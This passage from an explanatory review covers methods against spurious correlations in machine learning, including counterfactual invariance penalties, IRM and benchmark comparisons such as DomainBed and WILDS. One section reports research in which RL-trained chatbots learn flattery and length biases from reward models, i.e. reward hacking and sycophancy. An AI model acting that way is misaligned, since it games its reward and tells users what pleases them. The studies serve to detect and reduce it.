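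Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk under two further assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, which rules out features like the joke, and each value of the attribute must occur with more than one label. The idea of the proof is that if using the genre lowers a predictor's risk, it does so on certain combinations of genre and rating. Another environment in the permitted set contains mostly the reverse combinations, and using the genre raises the risk there.

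### Reviews and negation words

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT. Their first data set consisted of Amazon clothing reviews with an artificial attribute. For each review, they chose one of two meaningless suffixes by coin toss and attached it to very common words such as "the". They then sampled the reviews to associate the suffix with the star rating, so that the two agreed in only 30% of cases. The problem is anti-causal. Because the researchers knew exactly how they had altered the text, they could produce the true counterfactual for every review.

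With the conditional penalty, which matches this structure, swapping the suffix changed the predicted label for only 1.4% of reviews, with little loss of accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

In the second experiment, the attribute was the sentiment of real product reviews, approximated by star rating. In the causal version, the model predicted helpful votes. In the anti-causal version, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". For the stress test, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both versions, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these changes. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

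The researchers also used these reviews to test the models under distribution shift. In training, 30% of positive reviews had the positive label, and 30% of negative reviews had the negative label. They then raised both percentages in a series of test sets. As these rose, the accuracy of the unpenalized models fell sharply, and at 80% the causal-direction model did worse than guessing. The accuracy of models with the matching penalty fell much less, but they were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions because they no longer used the sentiment.

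This is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, though the researchers created the associations themselves. In the causal version, they required a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Strictly speaking, sentiment then affects the label directly instead of sharing a cause with it. The marginal signature holds either way, so this doesn't undermine the comparison of penalties.

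Veitch and colleagues tested an association they hadn't created, using the MultiNLI sentence pairs with negation words as the attribute. Crowdworkers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the problem is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The improvement is a little puzzling because a later analysis by Bell and colleagues suggested that negation isn't the main reason the worst group is hard.

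### Which invariance suits which structure

The data in these experiments included the attribute. Wang and Veitch ask what to do when the attribute is unknown but the data come from several environments, as with IRM. An environment isn't an attribute in this sense. If reviews come from two websites, an analyst may want predictions that don't depend on sentiment, but has no reason to want the text to be unaffected by the website.

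Veitch et al. prove that only the causal structures in their three examples (retinal photographs, medical tests and product reviews) fit their assumption of a confounder whose distribution varies between environments. The table lists what each structure implies for counterfactually invariant features.

| Causal structure | What stays equal across environments | Is one predictor based on these features best everywhere? |
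|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, such as retinal photographs | Features given the label | Yes, if the label is equally common everywhere |
| Confounded outcome, such as helpful votes | Features | Not without further assumptions |
| Confounded descendant, such as medical tests that include causes and effects of a disease | Label given the features | Yes |

Enforcing a condition that doesn't match the structure may make the model rely more on $Z$, as the marginal penalty did in the clothing-tag experiment. Wang and Veitch point out that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, but researchers often don't test any methods on them that compare the features given the label.

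In the anti-causal case, a change in label frequencies can increase the risk only by a limited amount. The risk in a new environment $e'$ equals the training risk with each example weighted by $P_{e'}(Y)/P_e(Y)$. If positive cases go from 50% to 80% of the total, the weights are 1.6 for positive cases and 0.4 for negative ones, so the risk can grow by at most 60%.

IRM, which compares the average label for given features, suits the confounded-descendant structure. In anti-causal problems it can reject good features when label frequencies differ between environments, as in the earlier example of tumours at two hospitals.

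In Colored MNIST, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. Suppose we resample one environment so that 80% of its pictures have the label 1. When the digit indicates 1, it is then right 92% of the time in that environment, compared with 75% in a balanced one, so IRM would reject the digit along with the colour. Wang and Veitch confirmed in a simpler version of the task that IRM fails when the label frequencies differ. Reweighting the examples so that every environment has the same label frequencies fixes this. Researchers who use IRM often do this already without reporting it, but according to Wang and Veitch, reweighting amounts to assuming a different causal structure.

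For all three structures, someone who could alter each input in every way that a change in $Z$ would, and forced the features to stay the same, would get the best invariant predictor. This is an ideal version of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the examples. In practice, nobody can produce all the alterations when $Z$ is unknown, and some alterations change the label. Recolouring the bird in a photograph, for instance, may turn it into another species. Wang and Veitch still expect augmentation to help in most cases, as long as the alterations don't change the label.

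### When the attribute is a cause of the label

Veitch and colleagues name two main limits of their work. It assumes that $X_Z^\perp$ is statistically independent of the attribute, apart from any link through the label. If the two share another common cause, the penalty removes more information than necessary. They also don't know how to extend the method to tasks with a more complicated structure, such as question answering.

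Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, develop the approach further for cases where a robust predictor could match any other on the training distribution, but the model learns the shortcut first. They also use a recorded attribute to enforce independence conditions from the causal graph. They report that this makes models more robust, and that it makes better use of limited data than ordinary regularization even when there is no shortcut to remove.

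Both methods assume that the attribute doesn't cause the label, but in medicine it often does. A high body mass index, for example, can thicken the heart muscle, and it also affects the electrocardiogram (ECG) that doctors use to detect the condition. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) show that invariance is then the wrong goal. If the share of patients with a high body mass index rises, the disease becomes more common, which violates the assumption that label frequencies stay constant. The probability of disease given both the ECG and the attribute does stay constant, so the model should receive the attribute as an input.

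In one of their simulations, a high reading indicated disease in one group of patients and a low reading indicated it in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training data. A model that used only the reading did worse than random guessing when that group exceeded about 80% of test patients. Makar and colleagues' method wasn't reliably robust either. A model that also used the group as an input stayed as accurate as possible at every proportion. When the researchers simulated a spurious attribute instead, the invariant model was slightly more robust than the model that used only the reading, and adding the attribute as an input could make performance worse.

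The effect was much smaller in real data. Blaas and colleagues trained networks on about 22,000 ECGs and tested them on samples with more and more patients over 74. Giving the networks the patient's age produced small and inconsistent gains, though it did no harm. They suspect that the disease affects the ECG much more strongly than age affects the disease.

### Reward models for chatbots

Chatbot developers have recently begun to use these ideas. They often train a chatbot using a reward model, which learns to score responses from pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the chatbot may become long-winded or flattering whether or not its answers improve.

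Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the MMD penalty when training the reward model. For response length, they sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' distributions. Their "unconditional" version compares the bins using all responses together, and the "conditional" version makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected responses.

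To test for sycophancy, they planted a correlation in a small set of questions by adding "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20% probability. They then trained chatbots with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses to 92.67% of the questions. That share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

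The theory of Veitch and colleagues can explain this difference. The experimenters added the phrase according to which response was preferred, so a response's quality is independent of the phrase only once we know whether the response was preferred. Responses with the phrase are better on average because 80% of them are preferred, so the unconditional penalty also discourages the reward model from recognizing quality. Wang and colleagues had derived only the unconditional version from their causal graph, and added the conditional one for practical reasons.

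The conditional penalty didn't always perform best. In one experiment, the models learned to classify film reviews from data in which positive reviews always mentioned a certain concept, such as music. The results in the table are averages over three concepts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on reviews that mention the concept | Size of the bias towards one label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.2 |
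| Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Unconditional penalty | 88.0% | 11.7 |

On restaurant reviews, by contrast, both penalties raised accuracy from about 70% to 98%. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work. In a test of decisions about people of different ages, races and sexes, the average measure of discrimination fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

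The direction of a bias can also differ between tasks. *Beyond Reward Hacking* treats length as something reward models favour, but *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave markedly lower scores to longer answers. A penalty on any dependence on length applies to both cases, whereas subtracting points for length would make the second bias worse.

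Another approach is to produce the counterfactual examples directly. If the examples are accurate, this avoids the gap between the signature and invariance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method in which a language model rewrites answers to change mainly one quality that ought to matter. The method also pairs two answers with a question to which neither is relevant, and labels the pair a tie. The reward model can learn from these ties that bullet points, for example, deserve no credit unless the content answers the question.

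Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, change how the chatbot learns from the reward model but leave the reward model itself unchanged. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. When they gave a popular reward model the same response to both prompts in a pair, it tended to score the response higher if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

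Their reinforcement learning algorithm compares each response only with others to the same prompt. This cancels a constant bonus for one group, but not a difference between groups in which responses score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone for women and a direct list for men, the chatbot learns to answer them differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

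The most successful of the four remedies compares responses to the same prompt. For a question about a female patient, it takes the responses written for her and those written for the male patient, with "he" changed to "she", and penalizes any difference between the two sets' average scores. It does the same for the question about the male patient. Three language models judged the resulting answers to be the most consistent between groups, and the chatbot kept most of its gain in helpfulness.

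A simpler remedy, which pushes the chatbot towards the same next word under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but the chatbot began to insert short remarks about the person's race or gender into free-form answers. A stress test that checks a single predicted label would miss these remarks. All four remedies slowed the growth of differences between groups during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it. Demir and colleagues conclude that reward models themselves need to become less sensitive to irrelevant information about people.

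## Do these methods beat ordinary training? The benchmark studies

Researchers usually test a new method on data where they know which cue is unreliable, but people who use the method seldom know that, and they can't check the result in a new environment before relying on it. Several groups have therefore compared IRM, group DRO and their rivals with ordinary training on many data sets under the same rules. In most of these comparisons, ordinary training did about as well as any other method.

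Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran one of the largest benchmark studies, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Both had co-written the IRM paper a year earlier, so they had no obvious reason to want IRM to fail.

### DomainBed

Their test suite, DomainBed, covers domain generalization, which means training on several environments and predicting in a new one that supplied no training data. It has seven image collections, including a set of rotated digits, Colored MNIST, and the camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues. In another, PACS, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

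Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms: ERM, IRM, group DRO with environments as the groups, four methods that match feature distributions across environments, and two that change how training combines the environments. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and hidden environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

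The 20 tries produce 20 networks, and someone has to pick one. DomainBed has three rules for this:

- **Training-environment validation.** Hold back a fifth of the data from each training environment, and keep the network that is most accurate on the pooled held-back data.
- **Leave one environment out.** Train several times with the same settings, each time without one of the training environments, and test on the one left out. Keep the settings with the best average, then retrain on everything.
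- **Oracle.** Keep the network that is most accurate on held-back data from the test environment itself.

The oracle breaks the rules of the problem, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid method. They include it to see how much a better choice could improve accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven collections.

| Rule for choosing | ERM | IRM | Best rival |
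|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. The method labelled MMD matches their whole distributions, using the same distance as Veitch and colleagues' penalty. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. Most of IRM's deficit under the first rule comes from one collection, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On the camera-trap pictures, IRM scored slightly higher than ERM, 47.9% against 47.2%.

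ERM also beat the best published results of more specialized methods on four of the collections (on PACS, 85.7% accuracy against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, heavier data augmentation and careful tuning. The rival methods might improve with the same changes, so they don't claim that the earlier papers were wrong. But a paper that compares a new method with a weak version of ERM can easily report a gain that comes only from the weak baseline.

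### Choosing a model without seeing the test environment

The results on Colored MNIST depend almost entirely on the rule for choosing.

| Rule for choosing | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These are averages over three hidden environments, and only one of them has reversed colours. A network that scored 73% in each of the other two and 10% in the reversed one would average 52%, which is close to chance and hides the near-total failure in the reversed environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms do well in two environments and very badly in the third.

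When the reversed environment is the hidden one, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the validation pictures and the digit for only 75%. A network that ignores colour therefore scores worse on validation than one that uses it, so the first rule rejects it, even though IRM may well have produced such networks among its 20 tries. The second rule leaves out one of only two training environments, so IRM has a single environment to train on and nothing to compare it with. The oracle uses pictures with the reversed colours to choose, so it keeps a network that ignores colour.

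The original IRM experiments also relied partly on test accuracy to pick the settings. On the other six collections, though, picking settings by test accuracy doesn't help IRM, which averages 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any rule for choosing them assumes something about how the test environment relates to the training ones, which is the same kind of assumption that distinguishes the methods themselves. They conclude that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete. That seems right, and most methods in this literature lack such a rule. Limiting the search to 20 tries may favour ERM, because IRM has the same settings to tune plus the weight of its penalty. But the oracle results on the six other collections suggest that a better choice among those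 20 wouldn't have closed the gap.

### Hospitals and camera traps

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own data sets, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons rather than train only on photographs. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets of this more realistic kind. They worked with specialists in each field and kept only shifts that clearly hurt ordinary models. They also set aside extra environments for choosing the settings, so that nobody had to use the training or test environments for this.

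One data set has 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras around the world. Models train on photographs from 243 of the cameras and are tested on those from 48 others. The score, macro F1, rates a model on each species separately and averages the results, so rare species count as much as common ones. Another data set, Camelyon17, has small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Models train on patches from three of the hospitals. The fourth is used to choose settings and the fifth to test.

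| Method | Camera traps: familiar cameras (F1) | Camera traps: new cameras (F1) | Tissue: training hospitals (accuracy) | Tissue: fourth hospital (accuracy) | Tissue: fifth hospital (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

IRM's very low scores on the camera traps may be partly due to how it was implemented. Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the penalty is biased for cameras with few pictures, and half of the cameras have fewer than about 200. Group DRO classified about as many pictures correctly as ERM at the new cameras (72.7% against 71.6%), so its lower F1 score must come mainly from errors on the rarer species.

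The tissue results are noisy. Across ten runs, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, so IRM's 6-point deficit is a little under twice its standard error and group DRO's deficit is indistinguishable from noise. It matters more that IRM was slightly ahead of ERM at the fourth hospital, which was used to choose settings, but behind at the fifth. An extra environment for choosing settings is useful only if it differs from the training data in the same way as the test environment. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its images looked the most unusual.

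A little local data did help. Moving one of the ten test slides into the training set raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%.

IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine data sets where Koh and colleagues tried it, and group DRO scored below ERM on nine of ten. The exception in both cases was a collection of online comments, where the score is accuracy on the demographic group for which the model does worst. Group DRO, which was designed for this kind of problem, reached 70.0% there, compared with 56.0% for ERM. IRM reached 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attribute its gain to the fact that they showed the model more examples from small groups.

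### Accuracy on the line

ERM may be so hard to beat partly because accuracy in a new environment depends mostly on accuracy in the old one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of familiar and unfamiliar data sets, they plotted every model's accuracy on the unfamiliar set against its accuracy on the familiar one. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

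The line is straight only on an axis rescaled by the probit transform, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose, for illustration, that a shift subtracts half a unit from every model's transformed accuracy. A model with 84.1% accuracy then falls to 69.1%, and one with 97.7% falls to 93.3%, so the better model stays ahead.

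Miller and colleagues measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line explains. $R^2$ was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected imitation of that dataset. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models tested on images from later years and scored on the region where they did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

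An invariance method is worth using only if it lifts a model above this line. IRM's penalty usually lowers accuracy in training, so on a data set where models fall close to the line, one would expect it to lower accuracy in the new environment too. The benchmark results roughly match this expectation. Miller and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is unclear whether better accuracy in training is the only way, or even the best way, to improve accuracy in new environments.

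They also found exceptions to this pattern. On the tissue patches of Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals were between 50% and 95% accurate at the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures produced another exception.

Models that fall on a tight line may still rely on spurious cues. The lines lie below the diagonal, so all the models lose accuracy under the shift, and the same cue could be responsible in every case. If that cue becomes somewhat less predictive after the shift but not misleading, a model that relies on it can still be the best one available.

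### Do causal features transfer better?

Benchmarks of IRM test a particular algorithm, which might fail even if the idea behind it is right. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea more directly. They used 16 tasks that involve predicting outcomes such as income, unemployment, voting and hospital readmission from tables of data about people. The variables in these tables have meanings, so one can ask which of them are causes.

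They sorted the variables for each task using published research. For diabetes, they classed four of 25 variables as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also changes how people live, so they called such variables "arguably causal". High blood pressure and heart disease are among the effects of diabetes. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of variables, about 42,000 models in all, and tested them on new groups of people.

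In all 16 tasks, models that used all the variables were the most accurate in both the old and the new environment, to within error bars. Models that used the arguably causal variables came next, and models that used only the clearly causal ones came last. In seven tasks, these last models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

A smaller drop in the new environment rarely offset the causal models' lower accuracy. In seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all the variables than with the causal ones. The causal variables had the smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, and there it was because the causal model gave every patient the same answer. In the five tasks with clear effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, because models that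 used the effects alone sometimes did extremely badly there.

Eight tasks had enough environments for IRM, risk extrapolation and three similar methods, but none of the five outperformed a standard model that used the arguably causal variables. ICP identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where it was applied.

They repeated the comparison, removing or adding variables one at a time and then trying 500 random subsets of the variables per task. The only real exception was the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved the results. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal prediction either.

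The study is strong evidence about how to handle data like these, but weaker evidence about the theory. The invariance argument needs the complete set of causal parents, but for two of the hospital tasks the causal set contained only five of 7,491 variables. Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict the belief that real tabular data satisfy the theorems' assumptions, not the theorems themselves. They add that social scientists would not be surprised, since smaller classes, for example, may improve teaching a good deal in Tennessee and much less in California.

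*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) criticizes Nastl and Hardt for choosing variables by causal knowledge alone, without first checking for stability as a careful user of invariance would. Several of the causal variables in their study lacked a stable relation to the target, while many of the non-causal ones had one, so a model could only gain from using those non-causal variables. The criticism is fair, but it also implies that knowing the causes isn't enough to predict which relations will last.

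Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation. They argue that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the most accurate rule in one is the most accurate in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the input, but not when they also depend on the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, every combination of digit, colour and label occurs in every environment, yet the best rule changes completely. Their explanation therefore applies to tabular datasets in which the relation between the variables and the target hardly changes, so an invariance method has nothing to fix.

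### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Ignoring a cue can't improve a model's score on a benchmark unless the benchmark includes a shift that makes the cue misleading. As a made-up example, suppose the shape and background of an animal picture are each measured by a number with variance 1, and both numbers average 1 for cows and −1 for camels. A classifier adds the shape number to some multiple of the background number and picks a class by the sign of the sum. In use, only the background averages change, and the average for camels remains the negative of the average for cows.

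| Background's average for cows | Background ignored | Background weighted half as much as shape | Both weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 in use | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 0 in use | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| −1 in use | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

If the background becomes a slightly weaker cue, the classifiers keep their order, and a plot of their accuracies would show a rising line. If the background stops being informative, the order flips, and if its correlation with the label reverses, the best classifier in training does no better than guessing. In the toxin example, too, the pooled rule beats the rule that uses exposure alone if the instrument loses only half its sensitivity, so ERM would look like the more robust method on a benchmark with that shift.

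Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks resemble the 0.8 row. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and prove that accuracy on the line should disappear when those conditions hold. If better accuracy in training goes with better accuracy in the test environment, that is therefore a warning sign that the benchmark isn't measuring what the invariance methods are designed to do. They found this pattern in most of the leading data sets they audited. They list the few that pass, and advise looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that suddenly change how variables relate.

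Colored MNIST clearly has the right kind of shift. By this test, the satellite images that Miller and colleagues studied do not, because models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall so close to a line. Camelyon17 is a less clear case. It lacks that warning sign because the accuracies don't follow a line, but IRM still didn't beat ERM on it. The right kind of shift can give an invariance method a chance to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

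This reply discounts the benchmarks on which ERM does well, but its conditions concern the data, not which method wins. It doesn't show, however, that harmful shifts are common in practice. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to produce real data sets where the methods succeed. They mention two medical candidates themselves: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinic's information system.

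There is some evidence that harmful shifts occur outside constructed examples. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data, and attributes them to spurious features. It also suggests that accuracy on the two kinds of data rises together under small shifts but not under larger ones, and that hardly any feature remains useful under extreme shifts.

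*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with many irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. The model uses the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which does little harm until those features change. A negative correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on the background.

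A rising line can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks and found subsets where the line breaks down. Such a search will find some of these subsets by chance in almost any data, but the researchers report that the examples in theirs have something recognizable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If they are right, the most accurate models can do well on average and still do badly on a group of cases, much as average accuracy on Waterbirds hides poor accuracy on images of waterbirds on land.

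### Larger models and recent comparisons

All of the image networks in DomainBed except those for digits were pretrained on a large general collection, and most recent work starts from models pretrained on much larger collections. According to *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025), CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, is now one of the most widely used starting points. Ordinary fine-tuning of such models remains a strong baseline.

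The effect of pre-training depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet followed the same line as other models on the satellite images but a different one on the camera traps. On Camelyon17, pre-training did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

It also makes the older benchmarks harder to interpret. Holding out the sketches in PACS tests a model on something new only if it has never seen sketches, and a model trained on a large part of the web has seen many. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale training sets may contain the domains that a benchmark holds out. A high score may then reflect wider coverage rather than a better ability to generalize. For someone who only wants the model to work, wider coverage is just as good, provided the web covers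 the new environment. It may not cover pictures from a particular hospital's scanner. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in use, but that it doesn't in some critical situations.

Findings on the standard benchmarks are much the same in 2026 as they were in 2020. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of pooled ERM a persistent puzzle. It cites the 2025 paper introducing ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ordinary training, which reports that ERM++ beats all recent specialized methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives DomainBed's finding as its reason for running a similar check on models that combine several kinds of input.

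Accuracy often differs less between methods than between two measurements of the same method. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both published and reproduced accuracies for ERM and CORAL.

| Data set | ERM, published | CORAL, published | ERM, reproduced | CORAL, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 66.5% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
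| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 46.1% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 41.6% |

On the camera-trap data, CORAL leads by 1.5 points in the published figures but trails by 7.4 points in the reproduced figures. A reported gain of two or three points over ERM deserves caution until someone else has measured it.

New papers still report gains of about that size. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) compares methods on top of a frozen pre-trained network. ERM and IRM both score 62.2% on PACS, and they score 56.5% and 56.1% on Office-Home. The paper's own causal method improves the averages on three collections by 2 to 4 points. Freezing the network makes the comparison cleaner, because any difference must come from the training objective. But ERM reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, where training could adjust the whole network, so the gain may not hold in the setting practitioners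 would use.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why the two sets of results differ. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, which favours methods that use environments or groups. In collections like DomainBed's, the shifts are subtle and spread over many features, so the conditions these methods need to succeed are less likely to hold. Even in the favourable case, the advantage can be small. On one version of the coloured digits, with 500 training examples, IRM was 72.0% accurate in the new environment and ERM was 69.0% accurate. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%, and a network given only grey pictures reached 93.0%.
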